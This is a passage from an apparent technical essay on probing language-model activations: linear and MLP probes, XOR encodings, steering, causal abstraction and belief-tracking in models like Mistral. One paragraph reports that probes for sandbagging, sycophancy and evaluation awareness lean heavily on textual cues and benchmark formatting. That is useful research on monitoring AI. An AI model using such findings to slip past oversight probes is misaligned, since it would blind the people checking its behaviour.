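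In these terms, a failed linear probe and a successful MLP don't contradict each other, because they measure the information usable by different families of probes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information. But the definition doesn't settle whether the model or the probe computed the concept. A linear probe gets 0 bits and an MLP gets 1 bit both when the network stores the two inputs of an XOR without combining them and when it has computed the XOR and stored the result in a band.

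The choice of V also remains open. Hewitt and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the form of the encoding, and recommend choosing it for reasons outside the theory. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, propose a stricter rule. They prove that if two networks with linear final readouts always produce the same output scores, then under mild conditions their last activations h and h′ are related by

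h′ = Ah + b

where A is an invertible matrix. A good family of probes should therefore find the same concepts before and after such a change. If the family must also be a linear space of finite dimension, it has to consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are degree 1 and quadratic probes are degree 2.

This gives researchers a natural order for strengthening probes. An XOR of two independent features needs degree 2, and an XOR of three needs degree 3. The theorem isn't a good reason to discard MLP probes, though. An MLP's first layer can absorb A and b, so the family of MLPs with 64 hidden units also stays the same under the change. The theorem excludes this family only because the sum of two such MLPs can require 128 units, so they don't form a linear space. And the proof that A and b exist covers only the last layer, whereas most probing is done on the middle ones.

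### How two hidden units compute XOR

The two-unit formula for XOR also works when the two features are directions in a much larger activation. Suppose that the activation is

h = h₀ + x₁u + x₂v

where x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, and u and v are the directions that represent them. The probe first needs weights w for which w·u = 1 and w·v = 1. Such weights exist whenever u and v are linearly independent. With a constant b that cancels w·h₀, the weighted sum w·h + b equals x₁ + x₂.

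Both hidden units use this sum, but with different thresholds, and r again sets negative values to zero:

| x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Unit 1: r(sum) | Unit 2: r(sum − 1) | Unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Unit 1 counts how many features are present. Unit 2 is active only when both are, so subtracting it twice from Unit 1 cancels the count in the last row. The result is the XOR, and the probe did the entire calculation.

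Making the MLP smaller therefore helps little, since two hidden units are enough for the probe to compute the concept itself. A control task with random labels doesn't help either, because it detects memorisation, and this probe has learned a rule that works on new examples. Many interesting concepts have the same form. For instance, if there are two boxes, a character has a false belief about where her ball is exactly when it is in one box and she thinks it is in the other.

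### Testing the ingredients alone

An MLP probe could build the concept itself from simpler features. We can test for this by training a second probe on only those features. If it does just as well as the probe trained on the full activation, the first probe's success is no evidence that the network computed the concept.

Hewitt and colleagues provide a general method for this, which they call conditional probing. They train one probe on a baseline B together with the activation h, and another on B with zeros in place of h. The result is the difference in performance:

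Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

The baseline, B, was the vector a network assigns to a word before reading its context. One probe used B alone, and the other used B together with the activation, because the activation may lack information that B has. Suppose the activations encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. A probe on the activations alone would do worse than a probe on B, even though the activations contain exactly the information that requires context.

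The two comparisons gave different results. Subtracting the baseline's score showed 0.20 bits of additional usable information about parts of speech in ELMo's first layer and 0.16 in its second. Conditional probing showed 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information that the word's own vector already supplied.

To test for uncombined ingredients, a researcher can use them as the baseline:

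1. List the features from which the concept could follow, starting with the variables from the relabelling procedure.
2. Train a linear probe for each one, and round its output to yes or no.
3. Train an MLP to predict the concept from these rounded answers alone.
4. Train the same kind of MLP on the answers and the full activation together, and compare the two on held-out examples.

Published figures for Othello-GPT allow a rough version of the test. The linear probe for mine and yours is wrong on 0.4% of squares, and the linear probe for whose turn it is is wrong on less than 1% of positions. A wrong turn only matters for squares that hold a disc, which is about half of them on average. Multiplying ownership by turn should therefore give the right colour on at least

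100% − 0.4% − 0.5 × 1% = 99.1%

of squares. The MLP probes for colour reached 98.3% and 98.7%, so the ingredients alone can account for their entire success.

Rounding in step 2 is important because a probe's raw score can contain more information than the feature it was meant to read. In the BlueDot network, the square of the position along the food direction predicted "country" almost perfectly. An MLP given the raw food score would have recovered country from it, and the test would have wrongly treated food as the ingredient, even though whether a text mentions food is a very poor predictor of whether it mentions a country.

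A gain from the full activation may mean that the network computed the concept, but it may also mean that the researcher left out an ingredient or that the MLP read a listed ingredient more accurately than the linear probe did. Repeating the test with more candidate ingredients and better linear probes makes the last two explanations less likely.

The lack of a gain can also mislead. If the ingredients determine the concept exactly and the probes recover them perfectly, an MLP can reach 100% accuracy from the ingredients alone. The full activation then can't improve on that, even if the network has computed the concept and stored it nonlinearly, so the test shows only that the MLP's success is uninformative. The test is more useful for a concept such as anger, which a few simple features predict but don't fully determine.

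### XORs that language models compute without an obvious reason

Marks's experiments suggest that language models combine features even when the result isn't useful, which makes it harder to tell concepts from their ingredients. He formulated the claim that whenever a language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR, whether or not the XOR is useful. He had set out to disprove a weaker version of this claim but ended up supporting it.

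He also subtracted each group's average activation from the negated and unnegated statements. A linear probe could then no longer read "not", but one could still read its XOR with "Alice". In another test, he appended "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed" to random text, and linear probes again read the XOR of the two choices almost perfectly.

Marks himself gave two reasons for finding the claim implausible. One is that the model would need to reserve an enormous amount of space for combinations it never uses. Twenty features have 190 pairwise XORs, and more than a million XORs if one also counts those of three or more features.

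The other reason is that ordinary linear probes should then stop working when the data changes slightly. Let a and b be features with values +1 and −1, and let their product ab stand for the XOR. Suppose that the activation holds a with strength A along one direction and ab with strength X along another. A researcher trains a probe for a on data where b is always +1, so that ab equals a. A probe that uses the difference between the class averages then has the score

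(A² + X²)a

On new data where b is always −1, the sign of ab flips and the score becomes (A² − X²)a. If the two strengths are equal, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. In practice, probes often transfer well. Marks's own probe for true statements worked when he trained it on Alice's lines and tested it on Bob's, although transfer from plain to negated statements was much less reliable.

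A model can have both readable XORs and probes that transfer if the XORs are weaker than the basic features. If a basic feature is twice as strong as the XOR (A = 2X), the probe's score only falls from 5X²a to 3X²a, so its sign is still right. Marks's data fits this explanation. "Not" and "Alice" lay mainly along the first and third principal components of the activations, and their XOR only became visible from about the sixth.

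It is less clear why the XORs are there. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that randomly initialised networks are very likely to compute the AND of every pair of input features in one layer. Since a linear probe that can read two features and their AND can also read their XOR, useless XORs could arise without any training.

Marks tested that explanation by shuffling LLaMA-2-13B's weights. Linear probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" in the shuffled model, but on the XOR they did no better than 75%, the accuracy a probe for OR would get. He trained the probes on about 2,400 statements, fewer than the activations' 5,120 dimensions, so they could easily have missed a faint XOR. But the same amount of data gave near-perfect accuracy on the intact model, so training the model must have made the XOR far easier to detect. Marks thought the most likely explanation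 was that the model has many useful features, each slightly correlated with the XOR, and that a linear probe adds them up.

The strong form of the claim is probably false. Othello-GPT linearly represents whose disc is on a square and whose turn it is, yet linear probes for colour, the XOR of the two, stay near 76%. That network is small and was not trained on ordinary text, but Lee and Kondor also report a shortfall in Pythia language models. On a task that depends on agreement between tokens, adding one term to a linear probe, the product of two linear readings, raised its AUC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points.

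If the strong form were true, a failed linear probe would show that the concept isn't an XOR of two linearly readable features, because the probe would have succeeded on any such XOR. But there are exceptions, so a probe may fail because the model represents the two features without combining them, and researchers still need to test for this.

Marks's results cast more doubt on the usual interpretation of a linear probe's success. A linear probe can't compute an XOR from two separate features, so if it succeeds, something in the activations already depends on both. But that dependence may be a by-product that no later layer uses. Using a linear probe therefore helps researchers avoid mistaking the probe's computation for the network's, but its success doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

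### Probes that read the wording

Accidental XORs also give linear probes more ways to succeed without detecting the concept. Suppose a probe is trained to classify whether the statement "the sentiment of this review is positive" is correct, and half of the examples say "negative" instead. If favourable reviews tend to contain the word "great", the statement is usually correct when "great" and "positive" are both present or both absent. A linear probe that could detect this reversed XOR would look as if it had found the model's representation of truth.

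Cues in the text often explain a large part of a linear probe's success. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) found that probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias lost 8 to 38 points of AUC when the researchers removed text that gave the behaviour away.

A similar problem affects probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Benchmarks tend to have a distinctive layout, so a probe can separate tests from ordinary use by layout alone. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* partly controlled for format and genre, and found that linear probes mostly responded to the structured formats typical of benchmarks and failed to generalise across free-form prompts.

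A linear probe that drops to chance once the cues are removed has failed, and its earlier success doesn't show that the model linearly represents the concept. The model may still represent it nonlinearly. Anyone testing this with an MLP should remove the same cues first, because an MLP can exploit them at least as well as a linear probe can.

Removing cues is harder when they are part of what the concept means. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy but may only be recognising the word. Researchers can't delete the words and still test for their grammatical category.

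Shen and colleagues address this by reversing the prediction. Their encoding probe uses linear regression to predict the activation from a list of known features, such as word identity and grammatical category. They then remove one feature, refit the regression and measure how much more of the activations' variance is left unexplained. If removing grammatical category makes no difference while word identity is still on the list, there is no sign that the activations encode grammar separately. In experiments on BERT and several speech models, they found that syntactic and lexical features each contributed independently.

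An encoding probe is less useful after a linear probe has failed. Suppose the concept is the XOR of two balanced features. Because the encoding probe uses linear regression, adding the XOR to its list of features can improve its predictions of the activations only if the average activations differ between examples where the XOR is true and examples where it is false. A linear probe with enough data would then have found some signal too. An encoding probe can therefore help explain a linear probe's success, but it will miss many of the nonlinear encodings that a linear probe misses.

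Shen and colleagues also stress that their method is observational. It shows which features account for the activations, but not whether the model uses any of them to produce its output. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

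## Testing whether the model uses what a nonlinear probe finds

If the network uses a concept, changing the concept in an activation should affect the output in the same way as changing it in the input. Outputs that don't depend on the concept should stay the same.

Checking outputs unrelated to the concept helps distinguish the concept from the features it is computed from. Suppose a nonlinear probe predicts the XOR of two features that the network never combined. An edit can flip the probe's prediction by changing either feature, and the model's output may change because it depends on that feature, not on the XOR. In that case, other outputs that depend on the same feature should change too.

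### Three ways to change the concept

On the idealised axis from the BlueDot puzzle, texts that mention a country lie at −1 or +1, and other texts lie at −2 or +2. The sign shows whether the text mentions food. To make the network treat one of the other texts as mentioning a country, a researcher has to move its activation from −2 to −1 or from +2 to +1. Adding the same vector to every activation can't do this, because a step of −1 takes +2 to +1 but also takes −2 to −3.

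Gradient editing, which Li and colleagues used to change Othello-GPT's representation of the board, moves the activation in small steps that raise the nonlinear probe's score for the desired answer. If the probe's score for "country" is 2.5 − z², where z is the position on the axis, the slope is −2z. The slope is −4 at z = +2 and +4 at z = −2, so activations from both kinds of text move towards the centre. Once the probe classifies the activation as "country", the rest of the network runs on the edited activation. If the network uses the concept, its output should now be yes for country and unchanged for food.

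In a swap, the researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then copies all or part of the activation from the source run into the base run. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers by storing whether there is a one to carry. The base input is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source input is 18 + 11, which doesn't. If the model stores the carry and the swap replaces nothing else, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

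Copying the whole activation would bring in everything else about the source, so the model might answer 29. Researchers can avoid this by choosing inputs that differ only in the concept, such as two texts that are identical except that one mentions a country. Even then, swapping the whole activation only shows at which layer and token the model carries the difference, not how it encodes it.

Learning a new set of coordinates makes it possible to edit the concept alone, even if it is nonlinearly encoded. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, gives a general form, which for a single coordinate is

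h ← f⁻¹(f(h) + αe)

Here f is an invertible function that converts the activation into new coordinates, e picks out one of them, α is the size of the change, and f⁻¹ converts the result back. If f is linear, the edit is the same as adding a fixed vector to the activation. For a bullseye, f could convert the activation into something like polar coordinates, which describe a point by its distance from the centre and its angle. The researcher would reduce the distance from 2 to 1 and keep the angle.

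Nobody knows the right f for a real network in advance, so Kim trains it by swapping a coordinate between activations. The method takes an activation h⁻ from an input without the concept and h⁺ from an input with it. It replaces the chosen coordinate of f(h⁻) with that of f(h⁺), converts the result back to an activation, and adjusts f until the model's output shows the concept. If the network uses the concept, swapping the same coordinate should also transfer the concept between inputs not used in training.

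### Misleading edits and how to catch them

An edit to the activation can change the probe's prediction but leave the network's output the same, even if the network uses the concept. Suppose that only one direction in the activation affects the output. The probe gives this direction a weight of 1, but it also gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 400 directions that the network ignores. A gradient step moves the activation along each direction in proportion to its weight, so each direction's contribution to the probe's score is proportional to the weight squared. The useful direction contributes 1, and the others together contribute 400 × 0.1² = 4. The prediction may therefore change when the useful direction has moved only a fifth as far as it would need to on its own, which may be too little to change the output.

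To check for this, the researcher can train other kinds of probe on different examples and apply them to the edited activation. If these probes still decode the old value, the edit only exploited a quirk of the first probe, and the unchanged output isn't evidence about whether the model uses what that probe found.

An edit can also push an activation outside its normal range, where later layers may respond unpredictably. In the example above, the probe's score for "country" is highest at 0, a value that no real text produces, so a researcher who follows the gradient too far will end up there. Swapping reduces this risk because the copied values come from a real run, but replacing only part of an activation can still create a combination that never occurs. With learned coordinates, f⁻¹ can turn a small change in one coordinate into a large change in the activation.

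One check is to compare the distance between the edited activation and its nearest real neighbours with the usual distance between real neighbours. Another is to make random edits of the same size. If these change the output just as often, the effect probably has nothing to do with the concept. Researchers need to repeat the random edits at each layer because layers differ in sensitivity. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that, on arithmetic prompts in Gemma-2-2B, small random changes of a given size moved the output scores 3.5 times as far at the last layer as at the one before it.

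If an edit has no effect, the network may have another copy of the concept. Suppose there are three copies and the later layers follow the majority. Changing any one copy would leave the output unchanged, so testing each copy separately would suggest that the network doesn't use the concept, even though changing two at once would flip the output.

A probe at a later layer can reveal the extra copies. If it still reads the old value after the edit, the network has restored that value from somewhere else, and the edit has to cover more layers or tokens. If several kinds of probe read the new value at every later layer but the output doesn't change, the network probably doesn't use the concept for that output.

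### Steering vectors that work where readouts fail

Most published interventions use a simpler method called steering, which adds the same vector to every activation. *Steerable but Not Decodable* compares steering with readouts across 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models. Its steering vector, called a function vector, is the model's average activation over 15 prompts that demonstrate a task minus the average over 15 prompts without demonstrations. Steering counted as working if more than 10% of the model's answers were correct. The logit lens counted as working if the correct answer was among its top ten for more than 10% of the examples.

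| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

Naming a country's capital in Llama-3.1-8B was one of the clearest of the ten mismatches. With the function vector added at layer 4, the model answered up to 88% of prompts correctly, but the logit lens ranked the right capital in its top ten for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer.

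The author then trained an MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units for each combination, along with a control probe on shuffled labels. The MLP recovered the answer in five mismatches. It was the only successful readout in four of them, while in the fifth a logit lens with small corrections at each layer also narrowly passed the 10% threshold. The MLP's accuracy varied widely. It reached 91.2% for finding a word's first letter in Gemma, where the logit lens reached 8.1%, but only 11.8% for naming capitals in Mistral.

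The control removed six false positives, all from the task of naming an object's colour. In every model, the MLP ranked the right colour in its top ten for 82% to 88% of objects, but the control probe reached 88% to 99%. There are so few common colours that a probe can score this well by listing the most frequent ones and ignoring the object.

These results don't show that the models encode the answers nonlinearly, because neither version of the logit lens is a trained linear probe. The activation at layer 4 also may not contain the capital. The function vector may only specify the task, and later layers may then compute the answer. Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy mostly mapped to unrelated tokens when projected into the model's vocabulary, which supports this interpretation.

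### The probe gap as a predictor of steering

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* seems at first to report the opposite result, that steering worked best where the answer could be decoded with the logit lens. Each of its steering vectors is the average activation on prompts with one answer minus the average on prompts with other answers. Across 24 pairs of answer classes and five models, the rank correlation between the logit lens's best accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91.

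The two findings are compatible. The vector for the difference between two answers has to match the model's output step because it pushes the output directly towards one of them, while a function vector doesn't have to because it can start a longer calculation.

The probe gap, here the MLP's accuracy minus the logit lens's, is not the main predictor. The paper uses it to explain why steering fails:

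| MLP | Logit lens | The paper's interpretation | Expected effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | the concept isn't there yet | none by any method |
| Succeeds | Fails | the concept is nonlinearly encoded | none from a difference of averages |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | the concept matches the output step | works |

Gemma-2-2B seems to fit this scheme. For sequences such as the days of the week, the MLP probe was already 91% accurate at layer 5, but the logit lens scored zero until layer 18. Steering at layer 13 had almost no effect. For arithmetic, the gap fell from 88 points at layer 18 to 20 at layer 23, which was the best layer for steering.

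But nonlinear encoding probably isn't why steering failed. The author also trained a logistic probe, which was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including those where steering did nothing. At the earliest layers, the probe may only have detected words in the prompt. Still, a concept can be linearly readable at a layer where steering fails, apparently along directions that don't match the output step. A large gap of this kind is therefore only a warning that steering may fail.

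The correlations also look stronger than they are, because many concepts scored close to zero on both measures. Among concepts on which the logit lens was more than 10% accurate, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, although it was at least 0.84 in the other three models. Gender was one exception to the pattern, because the logit lens reached 50% but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 1.2 percentage points. The paper attributes this to "she" already having a probability of about 40%, which left little room for improvement. That isn't convincing, because the probability could have risen by another 60 points.

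### Matching any network to any algorithm

Steering with a fixed vector can miss a nonlinearly encoded concept. An alternative is to intervene in learned coordinates, but a flexible enough coordinate map f can make almost any intervention succeed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for causal abstraction, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network and on the algorithm have matching effects.

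To test such a claim, researchers choose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as the carry in addition. They train f so that when certain coordinates are swapped between two runs, the model's output matches what the algorithm would give if that variable were swapped. They then measure how often the two outputs match on new pairs of inputs.

The theorem states that some invertible f gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

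1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because an activation identifies its input, so f can map the activation to whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. Each output also has an activation that produces it, so f⁻¹ can always return one that gives the required answer. The function f then performs the computation that the researcher wanted to find in the network.

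The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second assumption if their numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce nearly all outputs in practice.

Their experiments show that training can find such functions too. In one task, a language model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a ball to" and has to continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm stores whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. With a nonlinear f, the match was perfect even for Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the 410-million-parameter version, an eight-layer f matched almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. With linear maps, the quality of the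 match followed the model's performance much more closely.

So a match can be meaningless even when the fifth assumption is false. But in a simpler task with a small network, one proposed algorithm failed to match, staying near 50% with every kind of map that Sutter and colleagues tried. They attribute this to an f that was too small.

One reply is that the theorem proves only that f exists, not that anyone could learn f from limited data or that a learned f would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues make this point themselves. When they used different names for training and testing, the match was poor, so their f had probably learned something about particular names. Testing on new names, objects and wordings is therefore a much better check than testing on new combinations of familiar ones. It also helps to train the same kind of f on an untrained network, because a match there can't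 reflect anything the network has learned.

Researchers could also avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps, but after a linear probe has failed, this would rule out a nonlinear encoding by assumption. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. They argue that the choice of class should depend on what the explanation is for, with particular attention to generalisation and prediction. They wrote that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model with a nonlinear representation of a causal variable. This makes linear maps a sensible starting point, but it doesn't justify ruling out nonlinear ones, since most searches have used linear tools.

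### Swaps that work through unrelated directions

Even linear maps can produce a false match. *Parasite Features* gives the example of a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on later layers. Suppose the neuron's activation is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman". Both subjects have a value of −1 along a separate direction for number, and the model writes a plural verb when that value is above 0.

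Suppose a researcher swaps the two subjects' positions along the diagonal between these directions. This adds 3 to the position of "man" along both directions, so its position for number rises from −1 to +2, and the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The swap itself created this connection between gender and the verb, so the result doesn't show that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

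The paper's experiments produced such swaps in Pythia-1B and in the carry test on Llama-3.1-8B. Rotating the activation space had not been enough to find the carry, but a slightly more flexible linear map made the swaps work. To find out why, the researchers moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional plane the map had selected and recorded the model's answers. Sums with and without a carry both lay in a region where the answers didn't change, whereas they should lie in regions that produce different answers if the model used this plane for the carry. The two groups were separated along one diagonal of the plane, but it was moving along the other diagonal that changed the answers by ten.

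The researchers then removed the plane from the activations. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. About 45% of sums of two random two-digit numbers need a carry from the ones digits, so if the plane held the model's only copy of the carry, removing it should have caused many more errors. As the paper notes, language models can compensate for removed components, so a small drop doesn't prove that the model never used the plane. The model may also store the carry somewhere else.

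## Probing for beliefs, emotions and other mental states

Psychologists often test whether a child understands other people's beliefs by telling the child a story in which something changes while a character isn't looking. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used such stories to search for beliefs inside Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model. Most of their linear probes failed to read what the character believed, an MLP did better, and steering worked along one direction but not another. These results are easy to misread because the label for a character's belief has the same structure as XOR.

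### Noor and the milk

The stories come from BigToM, a collection of tests about beliefs. In one of them, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a coworker replaces it with almond milk. The story ends either with Noor seeing the swap or with Noor not seeing it. Zhu and colleagues followed each version with a statement about the pitcher and labelled the statement twice, once for whether it is true and once for whether Noor believes it:

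| Noor saw the swap | Statement | True | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| no | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | no |
| no | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | yes |

Noor believes the statement exactly when "the statement is true" and "Noor saw the swap" are both true or both false. If t, s and b stand for truth, sight and belief, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, then

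b = t × s

This is XOR with the answers reversed. Since t² = 1, multiplying both sides by t gives b × t = s, and s averages zero when Noor sees the swap in half of the stories. Belief is therefore uncorrelated with truth and, by the same argument, with sight. A logistic probe given only t and s does no better than 50%, although the best line would classify three of the four rows correctly.

Disc colour in Othello-GPT was also a product of two variables, whose disc it was and whose turn it was. Relabelling was informative there because it revealed a variable that the network used to choose moves. It would reveal very little here, because Noor's belief matches the truth in the stories where she sees the swap. A probe trained on those stories alone would succeed by reading t, even if the model kept no record of what Noor believes.

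### Linear probes on 1,024 attention heads

Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its output here consists of 128 numbers. Zhu and colleagues trained separate linear probes on every head's output at the last token of the statement. They also trained four-way probes, which predict both labels at once. The table gives the best head for each task, averaged over 100 random splits of the data:

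| What the probe predicts | Layer of best head | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | 14 | 97.8% | 50% |
| The character believes it | 10 | 78.3% | 50% |
| Both labels at once | 12 | 79.0% | 25% |

Many heads could read the truth of the statement, but most were near chance on the character's belief.

The 97.8% accuracy may not come from detecting truth. Every story includes a change, so the true statement is always the one that names the later state. A head that only checked whether the statement matched the most recent milk would score just as well. Testing on stories in which the coworker leaves the pitcher alone would distinguish detecting truth from matching the most recent milk.

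The 78.3% is harder to explain away, because it is slightly above the 75% that the best line could get from truth and sight, and far above what a logistic probe should get from them. A line that classifies three of the four combinations of truth and sight correctly would be perfect on one kind of story and at 50% on the other, whereas the best head averaged 80.7% when the character saw the change and 76.2% when the character didn't. So a few heads probably carry a weak signal that depends on truth and sight jointly. It could be a representation of belief, or an accidental by-product like the useless XORs that Marks found in LLaMA-2-13B.

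Choosing the best of 1,024 heads inflates the scores somewhat. The paper's main text mentions heads scoring above 80%, but no head averages that much over the 100 splits. Zhu and colleagues tested whether their top ten heads beat 75%, and corrected for ten comparisons. If we correct for all 1,024 heads instead, six of the ten still beat 75% at the 5% significance level.

### Why the four-way probe doesn't need a belief

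Zhu and colleagues interpret the four-way result as a sign that single heads encode both perspectives together, including whether they agree. But the four classes are just the four combinations of truth and sight, which a linear four-way probe can separate perfectly. Such a probe computes one weighted sum for each class and picks the highest:

| Class | Score |
|---|---|
| True and believed | t + s |
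| False and not believed | −t + s |
| True and not believed | t − s |
| False and believed | −t − s |

In every row of Noor's story, the correct class scores 2 and the other three score 0 or −2. The scores are linear sums, but picking the highest one is a nonlinear step that combines truth and sight into a belief. The 79.0% is therefore compatible with heads that carry only truth and sight.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from the probes that the model keeps the character's perspective separate from the reader's. This goes further than the evidence allows. The probes show more clearly that the model tracks the facts from which one could work out both perspectives.

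### Steering towards a false belief

To find out whether the model uses these directions, Zhu and colleagues added them to the outputs of the 16 most informative heads while Mistral answered multiple-choice questions about what the character believes. The last column gives the share of stories for which the model answered correctly in both versions:

| Direction added | Character saw the change | Character didn't see it | Both versions |
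|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "the statement is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "false and believed" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The direction for the character's belief had almost no effect, but the joint direction doubled accuracy on false beliefs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong signal for the truth overpowers the belief direction.

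The scores of the four-way probe suggest a simpler explanation, which doesn't require a separate representation of belief. The probe's score for "false and believed" is −t − s, so its direction points towards "the statement is false" and "the character didn't see the change". A model pushed towards "didn't see" should do better on stories where the character missed the change and worse on the others, and Mistral did both.

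DeepSeek-7B, the other model in the study, shows the trade-off more clearly. The joint direction raised its accuracy on unseen changes from 47% to 74% and lowered it on seen changes from 73% to 63%. The share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering made the model choose the outdated belief more often but barely improved its ability to identify when the belief was outdated. In Mistral the share rose from 31% to 58%, so that model could probably already distinguish the two versions to some extent, but its bias towards the true state had hidden this ability.

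Some of the improvement may also come from the format of the answers. In three of the first nine answers that the paper prints as having changed from wrong to right, Mistral had already described the correct belief but given it the wrong letter. For instance, it wrote that Juan believes his tomatoes are ripe, but labeled this option b instead of option a.

The joint direction also raised accuracy on other tasks, from 30% to 40% on predicting what a mistaken character will do and from 22% to 38% on inferring a false belief from an action. On the second of these tasks, however, accuracy for true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%. On ToMi, a separate set of stories, the direction raised false-belief accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0%. A direction for "didn't see" would transfer in the same way, because all of these tasks depend on what a character saw.

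Zhu and colleagues checked whether steering had side effects by asking the model general knowledge questions, and its score stayed at about 57.5%. General damage to the model is therefore unlikely, but this check doesn't distinguish belief from the information it depends on, such as what a character saw. A more useful question would be "Did Noor see the swap?" If steering changes that answer too, the direction probably represents what a character saw.

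### An MLP probe without a control

Zhu and colleagues also trained an MLP probe with one hidden layer of 256 units on each head. They report that accuracy increased overall, and infer that some heads have more complex representational structures. They show the scores only as heat maps and report no control for this probe, such as random labels, an untrained model or a probe trained on truth and sight alone.

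That last control matters most, because an MLP needs only two hidden units to compute an XOR. To see how high the bar should be, suppose that a linear probe reads sight with 95% accuracy and that its errors are independent of the truth probe's. Multiplying the two answers gives the right belief when both are right or both are wrong:

0.978 × 0.95 + 0.022 × 0.05 ≈ 93%

An MLP probe score below 93% would then not be evidence that the model computed the belief. The real threshold for a single head could be lower, since few heads may carry both ingredients that clearly.

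*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probes CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for spatial relations such as "left of". In an early layer, an MLP probe scored 0.214 on the paper's scale. The same MLP scored 0.218 when given only a list of the words in the caption, so the probe's score in that layer could come from the words alone.

If the linear probe failed on a head but the MLP succeeded, the information can't have been missing. The model may have encoded the belief nonlinearly, or it may have represented what was true and what was seen without combining them. The test may also have been faulty, because each probe received only 128 numbers from one head, and a belief spread over several heads could still be linearly readable from the layer's full activation. If the MLP failed too, these three explanations remain possible, but the information may also have been missing.

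### Beliefs in a grid world

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to models that process video. Its dataset, GridToM, contains 1,296 short videos with text, in which two characters move between three rooms. When a character closes a door, it can no longer see what happens on the other side and may form a false belief. The researchers trained linear probes on the attention heads of LLaVA-Next-Video, and the probes were accurate for many heads from the middle layers onwards.

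This result looks much better than the one for Mistral, but the labels differ. Li, Liu and colleagues count an example as correct only if it combines the right perspective with the right belief. A linear probe can read this AND from the two separate features. In their plots, the four combinations of labels form separate clusters in one head's activations. Two independent features would also produce four clusters, so the plots don't show whether the model computes a belief from them.

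The dataset for the probes was also small, with 148 samples, 37 of them used for validation. On 37 balanced examples, the best of about 1,000 independent heads would reach roughly 77% accuracy by chance. It is unclear how much this affects the plotted accuracies, because the paper describes them as validation results in one place and test results in another, and the test set has 500 samples.

### Beliefs that the model retrieves when asked

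A probe can also miss a belief because it reads the activation before the model has retrieved it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about very simple stories. Suppose that Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer in four steps:

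1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and objects carry markers for their order. Bob is the first character and Carla the second. The paper calls these markers ordering IDs.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the token for each drink carries the markers of its character and object, along with its own. "Coffee" is then tied to the second character and the second object.
3. When the question arrives, the markers for Carla and the cup reach the final token. The model matches them with those at "coffee" and retrieves the marker for "second drink", which the final token carries in layers 34 to 52.
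4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that marker to fetch the word "coffee".

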